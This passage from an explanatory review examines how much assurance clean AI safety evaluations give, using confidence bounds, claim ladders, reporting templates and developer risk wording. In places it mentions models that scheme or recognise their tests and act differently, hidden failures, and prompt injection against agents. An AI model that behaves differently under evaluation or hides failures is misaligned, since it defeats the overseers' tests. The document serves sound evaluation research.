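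For either method to give 95 percent confidence in the fragment, each of the seven inputs would need a probability of about 99.3 percent. Similarly, if the evaluator reads her 95 percent bound as a probability, as Walley's model with *s* = 1 allows, the bound alone accounts for all 5 percent of the allowed doubt, and every side-claim would have to be certain. With about 4,600 clean trials, she could use a 99 percent bound instead, which would leave four percentage points of doubt for the side-claims.

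Obtaining the inputs is even harder than combining them. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. In place of experts, they used 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing 40 different roles. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It put seven between 62 and 73 percent and the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, at 19 percent.

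These estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points when the researchers repeated the procedure. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable without showing that the estimates are accurate.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that attaching numbers to a safety case is difficult, but that trying to do so can improve the case. More thorough cases tend to score worse because each added claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute numbers mean little and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. In an earlier study, only one of the 19 safety practitioners interviewed had a positive opinion of quantitative methods.

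### Kaur's ladder of claims

A safety case combines many kinds of evidence, while Kaur sets out what an evaluator can claim from a single clean result. Her ladder lists the number of independent trials each claim requires. For claims about shifting the odds, she compares the harm rate at the top of the column with half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
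| The harm rate is below a calculated limit | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The result doubles the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

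With 3,000 trials, the evaluator can make every claim in the first column and the top three in the second. For rates of 1 in 10,000 or less, she can report only her upper bound. A developer may also be claiming less than the ladder allows. Kaur points out that a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench supports a tenfold shift for a harm with a rate of 1 in 100. She considers this a stronger claim than any in current system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same result supports only the upper bound of 1 in 174.

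The ladder applies only to the distribution that the evaluator tested. A model with a hidden failure would satisfy every row.

### The reporting template, filled in

Kaur also proposes completing a 22-field template for each harm category before a clean result enters a safety case. The table combines some of the fields and fills them in for the running example, with *L* at 10 and even prior odds. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds.

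| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Practical help with an offence on a published list; members of the public who send one message |
| Procedure and trial unit | A fixed sample of requests; one request and its reply |
| Trials, harmful replies, replies per request | 3,000; 0; 1 |
| Correlation and effective sample size | 0, because she drew the requests independently; 3,000 |
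| Upper bound at 95% | 0.0998%, one-sided, with no correction for clustering |
| Smallest effect of interest and power | A harm rate of half the limit; such a model would pass 22% of the time |
| Chance of harm per trial under each hypothesis | 0.1% if unsafe, 0.05% if acceptable |
| Discrimination | 0.00072 bits per trial, 2.2 bits in total |
| Likelihood ratio required and achieved | 0.1 required; 0.22 achieved |
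| Claim supported | A model that is harmful once in 1,000 trials would pass less than 5% of the time |
| Coverage of real use | Unknown; the test included no encoded requests |
| Consistency across rewordings | Not measured |
| Success of attack families held back from training | Not measured |
| Can a feasible benchmark test this rate? | Yes; at the required ratio of 0.1, 100,000 trials are enough for rates above about 1 in 22,000 |

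The template reveals two problems that "No harmful outputs were observed" would have hidden. The likelihood ratio doesn't meet the standard set by her own *L*. To meet it, she would need 4,602 clean trials, or evidence that justified a prior of at least 69 percent for the lower rate. She also has nothing to enter in the three fields about behaviour outside the test.

Kaur shows how an evaluator might begin to fill in the coverage field. She compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

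The template would be more useful if it also included the instructions given to the red team, the rule for ending the test, and an expiry date. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the risk area named in the instructions changes what testers find about as much as the choice of model does, so an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for. The rule for ending the test matters because a team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get a clean run from almost any model.

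### What published results leave out

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result included exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the disclosures gave the correlation between trials, which a reader would need to interpret those counts. Kaur calls this review preliminary, and some newer disclosures give more numbers, such as the 300 election requests that Anthropic reported for Claude Haiku 5.5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red-team reports rarely measure what the same people could have done with a web search, so they don't show how much harm the model adds.

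Even a detailed result may be impossible to check later. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined a fixed version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to create. For each of the 124 eligible evaluations, they tried to reconstruct a published conclusion from the surviving evidence, and they succeeded with 14. The other 110 lacked something essential, most often a link between the evidence and the published claim, or the individual results needed for a comparison. In nine cases, the main thing missing was the record of the judge's decisions.

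The 110 failures don't mean those conclusions were wrong. Most of the evaluations still run, but a new run produces new evidence and can't confirm what an earlier run found. The figures also describe one collection at one moment, not AI evaluation in general.

Qin and Tong calculated each result they could reconstruct under every documented reading of the scoring rules. On AgentDojo, which tests attacks on AI agents, the published reading gave attack success rates of 20.8 percent for Google's Gemini and 27.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Another reading, applied to the same attacks, reversed the order, with rates of 32.0 and 19.7 percent. Claude had the lowest rate under both. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Claude was the most resistant of the three, but not a full ranking unless the developer also defends one reading. This is another case of partial identification, with uncertainty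 about the scoring rule instead of the judge's accuracy.

### How developers and institutes word their conclusions

Current rules require disclosure but leave the statistics to developers. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, cites the two main sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. Neither law sets a sample size, a confidence level or a method of inference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that a member of the US House introduced the FRONTIER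 Act in July 2026. The bill has not become law.

Anthropic mostly grades risk in words. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible". The evaluation organisation METR agreed with the rating but found several sub-claims weak without further analysis. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

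Those weeks count as a clean result, but one with no number of trials and no known chance of detecting a failure. Not knowing the chance of detection can be a serious problem. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that an incident during an evaluation in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. METR (2026) was more critical of another conclusion, finding that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

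Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that each argument alone would move an assessor from even odds to 20 percent for "unlikely" or 35 percent for "somewhat unlikely". If the four were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 2 percent. If they all failed whenever a model recognised its tests, the combined probability might be no lower than the 20 percent from the strongest single argument. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Stating probabilities would show how much that possibility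 matters.

A change in a verbal grade also doesn't show whether the estimate rose or became less certain. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk to "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. An assessor using ranges might have widened 0.1–1 percent to 0.1–5 percent to reflect greater uncertainty. Another might have moved from 0.1–1 percent to 1–5 percent because the evidence had become worse. Both could report the same change of label. Labels are also easy to get wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

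OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra was closer to a worst-case method. Its highest cyber category, Critical, covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI needed no prior to write this, because it claimed only that the evidence had not excluded the dangerous hypothesis. To make the claim checkable, OpenAI would also have to say what result would have ruled out Critical.

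None of these conclusions comes with a stated prior, set of priors or least favourable posterior, so readers cannot check any of them as an imprecise or conservative Bayesian result. The sum of doubts comes closest, but Barrett and colleagues applied it only to a hypothetical case.

### When a claim lapses

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest cyber test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) lists 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

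GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which by the zero-failure reasoning puts its success rate on this network above 78 percent. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 used the same one. AISI notes that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. It also reported a misconfiguration in the test.

An inability claim based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may still be true of that model, but it never applied to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A developer who had carried the claim over would have been wrong about every completed run. Other tests showed smaller changes between the two models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A claim that GPT-6 Astra can't solve those challenges still needs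 separate evidence, and developers will have to test the next version too.

A claim should identify the exact checkpoint, because a version number may not be precise enough either. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first checkpoint. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial control system test that no previous model had passed.

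A change in the system around the model can also leave a claim unsupported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months. Any claim that relied on those filters was unsupported for those conversations, even though the model had not changed. New tools have a similar effect. An assistant that gains a web browser can receive instructions hidden in web pages, which the evaluator's single-message test did not cover.

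Attackers improve even if the developer changes nothing. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in human expert time, that leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and that newer models have since exceeded the projection. At the 4.7-month pace, the length would grow about 2.4 times during the six months that the evaluator's claim covers. Attackers can use those newer models to write their requests to the assistant. The evaluator should shorten the claim's period or retest during it, and end the claim early if someone publishes a working attack or the mix of misuse requests changes noticeably.

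### A model claim for the running example

The evaluator's 3,000 clean trials alone don't justify a claim that the assistant meets its limit in use. If she uses a worst-case method, she can write only that she hasn't ruled out a model that is harmful on half of misuse requests. If she uses her set of priors or CBI, she can report the lowest probability that the assistant meets the limit, which was 73 percent for her set of priors and 89 percent for CBI, and state the priors behind it.

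Suppose she then gathers the missing evidence, including 350 misuse requests drawn at random from a limited release, all with harmless replies. She could now write:

> For three months from full release, fewer than 1 in 1,000 single-message misuse requests from the public will draw a reply that is harmful under the guideline dated 1 December 2026. This claim ends early if the developer changes the checkpoint, system prompt, tools or filters, or if anyone publishes a working attack. None of 3,000 independent test requests drew a harmful reply, so the harm rate on the tested mix is below 0.0998 percent at 95 percent confidence. None of 350 requests from the limited release drew one either, which alone puts the rate among early users below 0.85 percent, without assuming that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If we assign a prior probability between 1 and 20 percent to a hidden failure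 that causes harmful replies to at least 1 in 100 misuse requests in use, the probability that the assistant stays under the 1 in 1,000 limit is at least 98 percent. This figure depends on our other priors, which we publish with this claim, and on excluding the hypotheses below.

| Hypothesis excluded by assumption | Evidence for excluding it | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers missed harmful replies | They read every reply and caught all 59 known harmful replies mixed in as a check | They may miss up to 5%, which raises the tested bound to 0.105% |
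| The model is harmful on kinds of request that the test missed | The test covered every kind among 299 misuse requests from earlier logs, and 32 held-back attack families, including encoded requests, all failed | The upper limit rises to about 0.19% |
| A hidden failure harms between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 requests in use | The 350 live replies give only weak evidence; excluding it directly would take 2,995 | At 1 in 500 requests, the lowest probability of meeting the limit falls from 98% to 84% |
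| Later users send more dangerous requests than early users | Reviewers will check 350 randomly drawn misuse requests each month | The bound from the limited release no longer applies, and the claim ends |
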